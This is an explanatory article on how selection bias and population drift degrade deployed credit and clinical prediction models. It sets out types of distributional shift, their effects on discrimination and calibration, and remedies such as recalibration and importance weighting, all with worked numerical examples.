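# Selection bias and population drift in deployed prediction models

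## What it means for a model to meet a different population

A prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a loan applicant will default or whether a patient has cancer. Its developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes, and a bank or hospital then applies it to new cases. Selection bias and population drift are two reasons why the new cases may differ from the old. Selection bias is distortion that results when some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the records or to have a recorded outcome. Population drift is change over time in the people the model is used on. Either one can make a model perform worse in use than it did in tests.

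Statisticians write X for the inputs (age, income, the pixels of a scan) and Y for the outcome, which in credit scoring and much of medicine is a yes or a no. The model turns X into a score, usually an estimated probability that Y is a yes. The development data are the records on which the developers fitted the model and first tested it. The deployment population is the people or cases the model is then used on. Each has a joint distribution of X and Y, which is the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Any difference between the two joint distributions is called distributional change, dataset shift or distribution shift.

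Banks use prediction models, which they call scorecards, to estimate an applicant's probability of default, set credit strategy and calculate provisions for loan losses, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Calculating provisions requires accurate probabilities of default, not just a correct ranking of borrowers by risk.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

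Users turn a model's score into a decision by choosing a threshold, the level of risk at which they act. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a 20% risk of default, so it should refuse anyone above that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when that probability is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

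The quality of those decisions depends on the model's discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic), which is the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% will default.

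An invented scorecard predicts a default risk of either 10% or 40%, and 100 past borrowers received each score. Ten of the low scorers and 40 of the high scorers defaulted, so calibration is exact. Pairing each of the 50 defaulters with each of the 150 repayers gives 7,500 pairs. The defaulter has the higher score in 3,600 pairs, the lower score in 600, and the same score in 3,300. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 5,250 out of 7,500, or 0.70. The lender then applies the same scorecard to two other populations of 200 applicants each. We assume for now that it accepts everyone.

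| Population | Defaults at score 10% | Defaults at score 40% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.70 |
| A good year for jobs | 4 of 112 (4%) | 16 of 88 (18%) | 0.70 |
| Mostly safe applicants | 18 of 180 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.62 |

In the good year, defaults fall from 50 to 20. Four in five defaulters still have the high score and three in five repayers still have the low one, so the AUC, which depends only on those proportions, stays at 0.70. But the scores are no longer calibrated. Applicants with a score of 40% default at a rate of 18%, which is below the lender's threshold, so a lender that trusts the score will reject applicants it should accept. With the mostly safe applicants, every score is still correct, but the AUC drops to 0.62 because people who resemble one another are harder to rank.

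EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after cardiac surgery, continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before while its calibration worsened. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against an average predicted risk of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, against a prediction of 7.6%. Predicted risk had gone from about a third above the actual death rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The AUC alone would not have revealed this, since it varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. PredictD, a model of the risk of a new major depressive episode, instead underestimated risk in the US general population, despite an acceptable AUC of 0.708, according to *External validation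 of the international risk prediction algorithm for major depressive episode*.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC, a measure of discrimination, fell from 0.76 in their development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from greater similarity among the new patients, who were participants in clinical trials, rather than from flaws in the models.

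Poor calibration causes harm when decisions depend on a risk threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2-2011 (AUC 0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated their risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

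### What a held-out test supports

Developers do not usually take a model's fit to its own records as proof of anything. They set some records aside, fit the model on the rest, and measure its errors on this held-out test set. The textbook by Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains why this works. Suppose that the test cases and all future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Exchanging a test case for a future one then leaves the model as it was, since the test cases played no part in choosing it, and the average error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the average error to come. (Developers who look at the test result, dislike it and try another model have used the test set to choose, and lose the guarantee.)

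The estimate has a margin. Let L̂ be the error rate on n test cases and L the expected error rate on new cases from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L̂| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 1,000 test cases give a margin of 4.3 percentage points and 10,000 cases a margin of 1.4.

What the user of a model wants to know is a different number, the error rate in the deployment population. Call it L′. Its distance from the test result splits into two parts:

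L′ − L̂ = (L − L̂) + (L′ − L).

A larger test set reduces the sampling error in a model's estimated performance on the development population. It doesn't reduce the difference between the model's performance on that population and on the one where it is deployed, and we can't bound that difference from the development data alone without some assumption about how the two populations are related. A bank with a million test records can estimate precisely how its scorecard performs on people like those in the records, but the estimate may be wrong for a different group of applicants.

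The same-distribution assumption sets the second bracket to zero. When it fails, Seldin notes, the test results no longer represent the quantity of interest. Using a model can itself make the assumption fail. For example, forecasts of congestion on a network link go wrong once operators reroute traffic because of them. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) suspected that the assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". He quotes Hoadley's remark that the test sample ought to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the current one.

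Held-out tests still have value, but a test result needs a stated population and a reason to think the intended users belong to it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators require explicit limits on the tasks and populations a system is for, and evidence connecting the tests to those limits.

### How the two groups come apart

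The records may be a selected sample from the start. Hand gives the example of a diagnostic rule developed on cases from one hospital. Demographic, social and economic factors influence who seeks treatment there, who gets it and how ill they are, and it would be risky to assume that these factors operate the same way at another hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian tumour study at 17 centres in which 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Lenders face their own version of the problem because they find out whether applicants repay only if they accept them.

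Users can also create the mismatch by applying a model to people it was not intended for. The eFall model, for example, was developed on older people to predict their risk of falling. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* reports an AUC of 0.825 in that group, 0.777 among working-age patients of a mental health service, and 0.696 among those with learning disabilities.

Even a perfectly representative sample becomes less representative as the population changes. If a lender's applicants become younger, its model will score more and more people of a kind that was rare in the development data. Hand lists prices, products, competitors, the economy and the lender's own marketing as influences on customers, with marketing among the most important for who applies at all. In medicine, patients get older and treatments improve. Surgeons may also take on patients they would once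 have refused, one of the changes suggested in the study that reported the EuroSCORE figures.

Measurements can also change while the people stay the same. A hospital that replaces a scanner may feed its model different images of the same patients. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes a credit example in which a new provider enters a market and scores the whole population for a marketing campaign. Every potential customer then has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. A *Comment* on Hand's paper from the credit-scoring side adds that lenders may alter their systems and procedures at any time, which changes the data abruptly even though the applicants are the same. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* gives medical examples, such as diagnostic tests from different manufacturers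 and different cut-off values for the same predictor. Even a stricter protocol for measuring blood pressure may make predictions worse if the model was fitted to rough readings, because its weights suit those readings.

### A good fit to the wrong distribution

When a model does well in development and badly afterwards, people usually suspect overfitting. An overfitted model is too complex for the amount of data behind it and has fitted chance patterns in those records along with the real one. Its performance can look excellent on the development records and fall sharply on a separate dataset "even from the same population", as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* puts it. Its predictions tend to be too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A simpler model or more records of the same kind will often help.

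Hand was concerned that a model may describe its development distribution faithfully, neither overfitting nor underfitting it, and still fail because that distribution is the wrong one. In his account, the development data represent only one of a range of possible problems, and the user may have to solve a different one. More records from the same source would give a more detailed description of that distribution but would not correct the mismatch.

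Held-out testing exposes overfitting, because accidents of the fitting records do not recur in the test records. It does not detect a wrong distribution, because the test records come from that distribution too. Van Calster and colleagues point out in *Calibration* that in internal validation, where developers test a model on the population it came from, the average predicted risk will match the overall event rate anyway. Internal validation therefore could not have revealed the problem with EuroSCORE, whose predicted risks were too high on average.

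A population can also change between a model's development and its use. Van Calster and colleagues describe several models of hospital-acquired kidney injury that researchers developed on US veterans' hospital admissions in 2003, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks. All of them overestimated the risk by a growing margin in the years to 2012, while the AUC stayed around 0.75 and the incidence of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Overfitting alone would not explain the growing error, because it would make the predictions wrong from the start, not steadily worse.

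In practice, these faults can occur together in one model. A scorecard that was well specified at development may lose performance because its population has shifted towards inputs that were rare in the development data, even though the relationship between inputs and default has not changed. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) treats this as a case to rule out before blaming the model. Drift also weakens the defences against overfitting. Another *Comment* on Hand's paper notes that cross-validation and bootstrapping, which reuse the development data for testing, become too optimistic under drift and lead developers to choose models that are too complex. Hand advised preferring simple methods because the broad features of a distribution are more likely to persist than the fine ones. The *Comment* also favours restraint, but argues that without knowledge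 of the drift there is no reason to expect one heavily restrained method to do better than another.

Someone judging a model for a new population should first identify what has changed: the inputs (covariate shift), the overall outcome rate (prevalence shift), the outcome rate at a given input (concept shift), or the measurements (acquisition shift). They should then check who is in the development data, who is missing, and whose outcomes nobody recorded. The model should be tested on later cases or at another site before anyone relies on its scores, and monitored afterward because the population can keep changing. If performance falls, the cause should be found before anything is corrected. Recalibration, which rescales the scores to match observed rates, can fix risks that are systematically too high or too low. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* warns that it does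 not repair a model whose predictors relate to the outcome differently in the new population.

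## The kinds of distributional change and what each does to a prediction

Whether recalibration is enough depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed. Probability theory gives two ways to write that distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y | X), read "Y given X", is the outcome rate among people with the same inputs. P(Y) is the overall outcome rate, or prevalence. P(X | Y) is the mix of inputs among people with the same outcome, such as the incomes of defaulters or the scans of patients with cancer.

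Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. For example, different people may apply for loans, while applicants with the same inputs default as often as before. Prevalence shift changes the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), but leaves P(X | Y) unchanged, as when a disease becomes rarer but the scans of those who have it look the same. Concept shift changes P(Y | X), so people with the same inputs have a different outcome rate than before.

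These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X), so a change in P(Y) alone also changes the outcome rate at almost any given input. Read literally, nearly every prevalence shift is a concept shift too. The narrower name is still worth having because prevalence shift has a simple correction. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, avoid the overlap by asking first which way causation runs. They speak of covariate shift only where the inputs bring about the outcome, and of "prior probability shift", their name for prevalence shift, only where the outcome brings about the inputs, as a disease brings about its symptoms. (The list that closes their paper misstates the condition for prior probability shift. The numbered definition in the body is the one to use.)

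Neither formula represents the measuring equipment, so Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy and treat the image X as an imperfect record of it. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), so the same anatomy now yields a different image. In credit data, Z is the applicant's real finances, which the lender knows only through declared income, past payments and credit enquiries.

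| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Ranking (AUC) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | Outcome rate at each input | Usually moves, up or down | Holds if the model was right at every input |
| Prevalence shift | Overall outcome rate | Inputs typical of each outcome | Holds | Fails in the same direction at every score |
| Concept shift | Outcome rate at a given input | Depends on the case | May hold or fail | Usually fails |
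| Acquisition shift | Input recorded for a given person | The people and their real risks | Holds only if scores keep their order | Usually fails |

### Effects on scores and decisions

In the invented scorecard example, the "mostly safe applicants" case was a covariate shift that lowered the AUC but left every score accurate. A lender with a 20% threshold would still make the right decision on each applicant, but would refuse 20 of the 200 instead of 100. Covariate shift can also raise the AUC if the new population has more people at very low or very high risk and fewer in between.

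A model stays calibrated under covariate shift only if its predictions were right at every input. A model whose predictions are too high for young applicants and too low for older ones can look well calibrated on average because the errors cancel. When the age mix changes, the errors no longer cancel, and the average prediction becomes too high or too low.

The "good year for jobs" has the numbers of a prevalence shift. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, make the effect easy to calculate. The odds of default for an applicant with inputs x are

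[P(x | default) / P(x | repay)] × [P(default) / P(repay)].

Prevalence shift doesn't change the first bracket and multiplies the second by the same number for everyone. In the example, the overall odds fell from 50:150 to 20:180, a third of their old value. An applicant with a score of 40% had odds of 2 to 3 and now has odds of 2 to 9, a risk of 18%. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. A lender that knows the new default rate can correct every score by multiplying its odds by one third. If it leaves the scores uncorrected, it has to raise its threshold from 20% to 43% to make the same decisions as it would with corrected scores.

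A simulation in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to diagnosis. The disease affects 20% of people at a screening service, a third of a general practitioner's patients and half of hospital patients. Sick people's measurements average one unit higher than healthy people's, with the same spread. This implies an AUC of 0.76 in all three places. But a measurement halfway between the two averages means a 20% risk at the screening service and a 50% risk at the hospital, so a model fitted to the screening data would badly underestimate hospital patients' risk.

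Under concept shift, neither measure has such a guarantee. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model fitted to COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people had the vaccine. If vaccination lowered everyone's odds of dying by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same and recalibration would be enough. If it protected some groups much more than others, the model would rank patients in the wrong order, which rescaling the scores can't correct. Threshold decisions go wrong for every patient whose real risk has crossed the threshold but whose score has not.

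Acquisition shift can do mild or serious damage. Suppose a clinic's new blood pressure monitors all read ten points too high. In a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, this raises every patient's total by the same amount if higher pressure means higher risk. Every predicted risk is then too high, but the order of the patients stays the same. If the clinic replaces only half of its monitors, patients measured on the new ones will rank above equally ill patients measured on the old ones, so the ranking becomes less accurate too. Monitors that are only less consistent also harm both the risk estimates and the ranking, because a random error can put a healthy person above a sick one.

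### Predicting from causes and from effects

A clinic's case-mix is the mix of patients it sees. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new case-mix is then a covariate shift, which should change the AUC but not calibration. Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack in progress from chest pain and an electrocardiogram. A new case-mix is then a prevalence shift, which should leave the AUC unchanged but make the model miscalibrated.

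On this view, a change in a prognostic model's AUC at a new hospital is no cause for alarm, but a marked change in its calibration needs an explanation. The calibration of EuroSCORE, a prognostic model, worsened while its AUC barely changed. A different mix of patients would not produce that pattern if the score recorded everything relevant about them. Better surgery or a change in a risk factor that the score omits could produce it.

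van Amsterdam also argues that stability in both measures is weaker evidence of robustness than stability in one of them. If neither measure moves, the two settings were probably too similar to test the model.

The evidence for the theory is still limited. In published validations of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and the comparison used the AUC, which doesn't test the theory's predictions about calibration. Many real models also have both causes and effects of the outcome among their inputs, and a third variable may cause both an input and the outcome. For example, smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer, so when the smoking rate changes, both the ranking and the calibration of a model that predicts lung cancer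 from yellow fingers can get worse.

### Selection as a variable

To describe a selected sample, let S be 1 for people who enter the development data and 0 for everyone else. Developers see P(X, Y | S = 1), but they want P(X, Y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(X, Y | S = 1) = P(X, Y) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1)

The distortion therefore depends on how a person's chance of entering the data varies with X and Y, and there is no distortion if everyone has the same chance.

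If the chance that a case enters the data depends only on its inputs, X, the outcome rate at each input stays the same and the result is covariate shift. Castro and colleagues give the example of doctors who biopsy only the skin lesions that look suspicious. The biopsy results are sound for suspicious-looking lesions, but the data contain very little about the ordinary-looking ones that the model may later be used on.

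If a patient's chance of being selected into the data depends only on the outcome Y, the result is prevalence shift. Developers can cause this, for instance, by training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients when the disease is rare.

If a person's chance of being included in the data depends on both the predictor and the outcome, the data can show a relationship that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose that a disease affects 10% of people whether or not they have a certain symptom, and that 1,000 people out of 2,000 have the symptom. A hospital has records of everyone with the symptom or the disease, but of only a third of the people with neither. Its records then show the disease in 100 of 1,000 people with the symptom (10%) and in 100 of 400 people without it (25%). A model fitted to these records would predict a lower risk of disease for people with the symptom. Statisticians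 call this Berkson's paradox. Recovering the true relationship is difficult without knowing how the selection worked. Lenders risk a similar distortion if their staff accepted applicants because of facts that were never entered in the database.

As Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out, every case of selection on X alone is a covariate shift, but some covariate shifts could not have come from selection. Selection can only remove members of a population. If a bank no longer lends to students, its old records contain a kind of applicant that no sample of its present applicants could include.

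### When selection on the inputs does no harm

Selection on X alone leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. According to Hand, it is harmless for models that estimate P(Y | X) directly, provided that X includes every predictor of the outcome and the form of the model can express the true relationship. A rule built in one clinic will then work in another. Models that instead estimate P(X | Y) and convert it with Bayes' rule don't have this protection, because selection on X distorts the mix of inputs within each outcome.

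Tian (2024) shows why the form of the model matters, and credits the analysis to the statistician Shimodaira. Let θ stand for the numbers that the developers adjust when they fit the model, and θ* for their true values. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the θ under which the recorded outcomes are most probable. At any single input x,

E[log p(Y | x; θ*)] − E[log p(Y | x; θ)] ≥ 0,

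where E is the average over outcomes at that input. In words, the true values do at least as well as any others at every x separately. It follows that they also do best on average, however common or rare each x may be. A selected sample changes how much each x counts in that average, and with enough data the fit still ends up at the same place.

The argument fails when no setting of the model is right everywhere. Suppose that default rates are 4%, 8% and 28% at low, medium and high debt, and that the model can only fit a straight line. If nearly all the development data come from people with low and medium debt, the line runs through 4% and 8% and predicts 12% for high debt. A lender with a 20% threshold will then accept high-debt applicants it should refuse. With more high-debt borrowers in the data, the line would be steeper and wrong at other debt levels. Shimodaira proposed weighting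 each record by how much more common its inputs are in deployment than in development, so that the line fits best where the lender will use it. Weighting can't help with kinds of people who are absent from the data, and even a model of the right form will be imprecise where there are few records.

Hand thought only a brave person would confidently assert that both conditions hold. Hospital records rarely include everything that affects how ill a patient is, and the missing facts often also influence who comes to that hospital. Developers choose the form of the model partly for convenience, and in regions with few cases they may be unable to tell from the data that it is wrong.

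### An omitted predictor

Suppose that, at one income level, applicants under 30 default at a rate of 12% and older applicants at 4%. At first, 20% of the applicants with that income are under 30. Their overall default rate is

0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4% = 5.6%.

The lender then advertises to younger people, and the young share rises to 50%. The default rate at that income becomes

0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 4% = 8%.

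If the model includes age, this is covariate shift. The model correctly predicts 12% for the young and 4% for the rest, before and after the campaign. If the model has only income, it predicts 5.6% for everyone at this income, but their true default rate has risen to 8%. That is concept shift by definition, though no group of borrowers has changed its behaviour. On 1,000 such loans, the lender would expect 56 defaults and get 80.

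Whether a change counts as concept shift therefore depends on which facts the developers chose to record. In the COVID-19 example, vaccination is a concept shift for a model whose only input is a scan, but it could be a covariate shift for one that also receives the patient's vaccination status, if the development data included vaccinated patients.

The example also shows that Hand's condition is stricter than necessary. If the young share at each income had stayed at 20%, the rate would have stayed at 5.6%, and leaving age out would not have harmed calibration. An omitted predictor harms calibration when it becomes more or less common among people with the same recorded inputs. A developer who never recorded the predictor can't check whether this has happened.

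### Where the terms came from

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, and the definition that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from it mentions only a change in the inputs. In the opening chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey defined covariate shift as a change in P(X) within the model P(Y | X)P(X). The book also introduced the term "dataset shift".

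*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses this problem under the heading "robustness to distributional change". Its example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. The speakers may be saying the same words as before, so this is acquisition shift in the terms used here. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems so that researchers in each field can use methods from the other.

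Usage is still inconsistent, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y | X), the opposite of the usual meaning, and others that used "population drift" or "sample selection bias" as synonyms for covariate shift. Castro and colleagues call covariate shift "population shift". They use "annotation shift" for a change in how people label the same image, and "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease appears in the body. Hand notes that "concept drift" sometimes means a change in the definition of the classes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* uses "concept shift" for new or evolving classes, such as COVID-19 pneumonia, and includes changes in equipment under "data shift".

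One difference in definitions could mislead someone choosing a remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts acquisition shift as a type of covariate shift, defined as any change in the characteristics of the inputs. Acquisition shift usually doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires the outcome rate at each input to stay the same. If a monitor starts reading ten points too high, a reading of 150 comes from a patient whose true value is 140 and whose risk is lower than the reading suggests. The outcome rate at that reading has changed, so the guarantee that a correct model stays calibrated under covariate shift does not apply.

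### What the account covers and what it leaves out

Selection, drift, transfer between sites and new equipment can all be described as changes in the joint distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish these causes from the types of shift, because one cause can produce several types. Fraudsters who adapt to a detection model, for example, can change almost any part of the distribution.

The same paper treats simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y | X) as rare and currently impossible to solve. The second claim may be fair if the changes are unrestricted, but the first is doubtful. Castro and colleagues describe a tumour model developed mostly on older patients with a high-resolution research scanner and then used in ordinary clinics with weaker scanners. Both the patients and the equipment change in this example, which is not an unusual one.

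A model can also fail when no distribution has changed, because it may predict the wrong thing. Hand cites one definition of a good credit card customer that requires, among other conditions, purchases of more than $50 in at least 3 of the past 24 months. Someone chose those thresholds, and others might serve the lender better. A model can predict this target equally well in both populations and still be of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a wrong objective from a failure to generalise in AI systems more broadly, since a system with the right objective may still fail to carry its learned behaviour over to new conditions. If the lender later changes its definition of a good customer, the change can be classed as concept shift, but that doesn't settle which definition the lender should use.

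Wrong labels are another fault that can be the same everywhere. Hand considers the case in which a share δ of each class has the wrong label at every input. A true risk p then appears in the records as

p* = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p).

With a label error rate δ of 5%, a true risk p of 16.7% appears as a risk p* of 20%. A lender with a 20% threshold will therefore refuse applicants whose true risk is between 16.7% and 20%, though it would profit from lending to them. At a threshold of 50%, the errors would do no harm because p and p* are equal there. If the development and deployment labels contain the same errors, comparing the two datasets will reveal no difference.

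Costs can change as well. A lender that comes to lose nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should lower the highest default risk it accepts from 20% to 10%. If it keeps the old threshold, it will make loans it should expect to lose money on, even though every prediction may be as accurate as before. Results also depend on how staff use the scores, which is not a distributional change. Two hospitals with identical patients and scanners will get different results from the same model if doctors at one of them ignore most of its alerts.

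When decisions change later data, the change fits these definitions, but its label can be misleading. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk, their doctors respond with a treatment that halves it, and 20% go on to have the outcome. The outcome rate at those inputs has fallen, which is concept shift. If a team then recalibrates the model to 20%, doctors may withhold the treatment, and the risk will return to 40%.

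### Does naming a shift explain it?

One can object that the account classifies failures without explaining them. An analyst who blames concept shift for a scorecard's decline has said only that P(Y | X) changed. Hand describes a classification rule that made more errors over time on personal loans from a major UK bank in the 1990s. The rule's coefficients were fixed, so he concluded that the distributions of customers must have shifted. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show whether the economy, the bank's marketing or something else was responsible. The omitted-age example strengthens the objection, since the same event gets a different label depending on which columns are in the database. Even the basic definition needs explaining. In *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield asks what it means to say that two sets of data come from different distributions.

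The size of a distributional change does not explain its effect on predictions. A large change in an input that the model hardly uses may have no effect, while a small change near the decision threshold can alter many decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a difference in distribution does not by itself show that a model fails.

The best reply to the objection comes from causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Castro and colleagues add a node D (for domain) that records whether a case comes from development or deployment. An arrow from D to another variable means that the process that generates that variable differs between the two. In the lending example, age and income both have arrows to default, and D has an arrow to age. The absence of an arrow from D to default is a substantive claim that people of the same age and income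 default at the same rate before and after the campaign.

The lender can test that claim by checking the default rates of younger and older borrowers at that income in both periods. If they are still 12% and 4%, the change in age mix explains the whole rise from 5.6% to 8%. If the rate among the young has gone up to 18%, the diagram is wrong, D needs an arrow to default, and the lender should look for something that has happened to young borrowers. The formulas for P(X, Y) can't be tested this way, because they hold whatever the causes are.

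The diagram also affects the choice of remedy. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a change in image characteristics can shift a model's scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Someone who sees only the scores might apply a prevalence correction to a scanner problem, which can make calibration worse. Their paper proposes a way to tell the two changes apart automatically.

Analysts can rarely determine the causal diagram from the data alone. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing would not have changed a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It could have changed a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the same image, so in that case the image causes the label. The direction is harder to determine for a label taken from a radiologist's report, which may depend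 partly on the image and partly on blood tests that are not among the model's inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat card fraud as a problem in which behaviour determines the label, but one could equally say that a fraudster's presence causes the unusual behaviour, which would reverse the arrow.

Castro and colleagues accept that causal reasoning may not solve any of these mismatches by itself, and that the main challenge is identifying the right assumptions. The diagram states those assumptions openly, so others can dispute them, but testing them still takes data on the right variables. A lender that never recorded age can't compare default rates within age groups, so it can't tell from its records whether the overall rate changed because different people applied or because borrowers behaved differently.

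## Comparing the age and sex mix of the development data with the intended population

Age and sex are a sensible place to start when checking whether development data suit a new population. Hospital records nearly always contain both, and a hospital or lender usually knows roughly how old its future patients or applicants will be. A held-out test set can't be used to detect a mismatch with the new population, because it has the same age and sex mix as the rest of the development data.

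### From a table of cells to an overall error rate

The assessor begins by defining the intended population, such as the people who will apply for a lender's loan over the next year or two, or the patients a hospital will scan. Recent applications or appointment lists are a better guide to this population than national census figures.

The assessor then counts the people in each combination of age band and sex, in both the development data and the intended population, because comparing age and sex separately can miss a difference. For example, both groups could be half women and half under 40, but the development data could have 400 women under 40 and 100 men under 40 per 1,000 people, while the intended population has 250 of each.

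The next step is to measure the error rate and calibration in each age and sex cell on test records. The average of the error rates, weighted by each cell's share of the intended population, is the expected overall error rate in that population.

Suppose a lender's model makes the wrong decision on 10% of older applicants and 25% of younger ones (leaving sex aside to keep the example small). In the development data, 80% of applicants are older, so the test reports an error rate of

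0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 25% = 13%.

The intended population is half older and half younger, so the lender should expect

0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 25% = 17.5%.

The model and its error rate in each age group are unchanged, but every rise of ten percentage points in the younger share adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the model had performed equally well in both groups, the change in mix would not have affected the overall rate.

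Average predicted risks and outcome rates can be recombined in the same way, but the AUC can't, because it also depends on how the model ranks people from different cells against each other. For example, a model that uses only an applicant's age group might correctly assign a 12% risk to every younger applicant and a 4% risk to every older one. Its AUC would be 0.5 within each group but 0.64 over an even mix of the two.

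The calculation assumes that people in the same cell are alike in the two populations. If the older applicants at a new branch are poorer than those in the development data, the 10% may not apply to them. Finer cells reduce this problem but contain fewer records. With 200 younger applicants in the test data, a measured error rate of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Lenders also have repayment records only for the applicants they accepted, so the results for each cell may not hold for everyone who applies.

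### Weighting the records

An importance weight does the same job record by record. It is a group's share of the intended population divided by its share of the development data:

older applicants: 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

younger applicants: 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5

If the test data contain 1,000 records, the 800 older ones now count as 500 and the 200 younger ones also count as 500. The weighted error rate is 17.5%, as before. Weights have the advantage of working for other measures too. To estimate the AUC for the intended population, for example, developers weight each pair of cases by the product of their two weights. Developers can also use the weights when fitting a model, as Shimodaira proposed.

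Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 200 people are now standing in for 500. A common approximation for the loss is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted records that would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The loss grows quickly as younger applicants become scarcer in the development data. In the table, they always make up half of the intended population, but their share of the 1,000 development records varies.

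| Younger share of the data | Weight, older | Weight, younger | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | 0.5 | Undefined | 1,000 (misleading) |

Weighting fails in the last row because there are no records of younger applicants to weight, and their weight would be 0.50 divided by zero. The weighted error rate is therefore the older applicants' 10%, far below the true 17.5%. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 because half the intended population is missing. It can't be detected from the effective sample size, because every remaining record has the same weight and the formula returns the full 1,000. A model can still produce a score for a 22-year-old by extending the pattern it found in older people, but the data can't be used to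 check whether that score is right.

*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting on 166,394 Swedish patients who had left hospital after a heart attack. The outcome was cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days, which 351 patients had. The researchers split the records by age into an "old" set and a "new" set, to imitate a hospital whose patients had changed. They then used logistic regression to estimate how likely each record was to belong to the new set, based on seven characteristics, including age, sex and kidney function. Each record's weight was its odds of belonging to the new set, adjusted for the sizes of the two sets.

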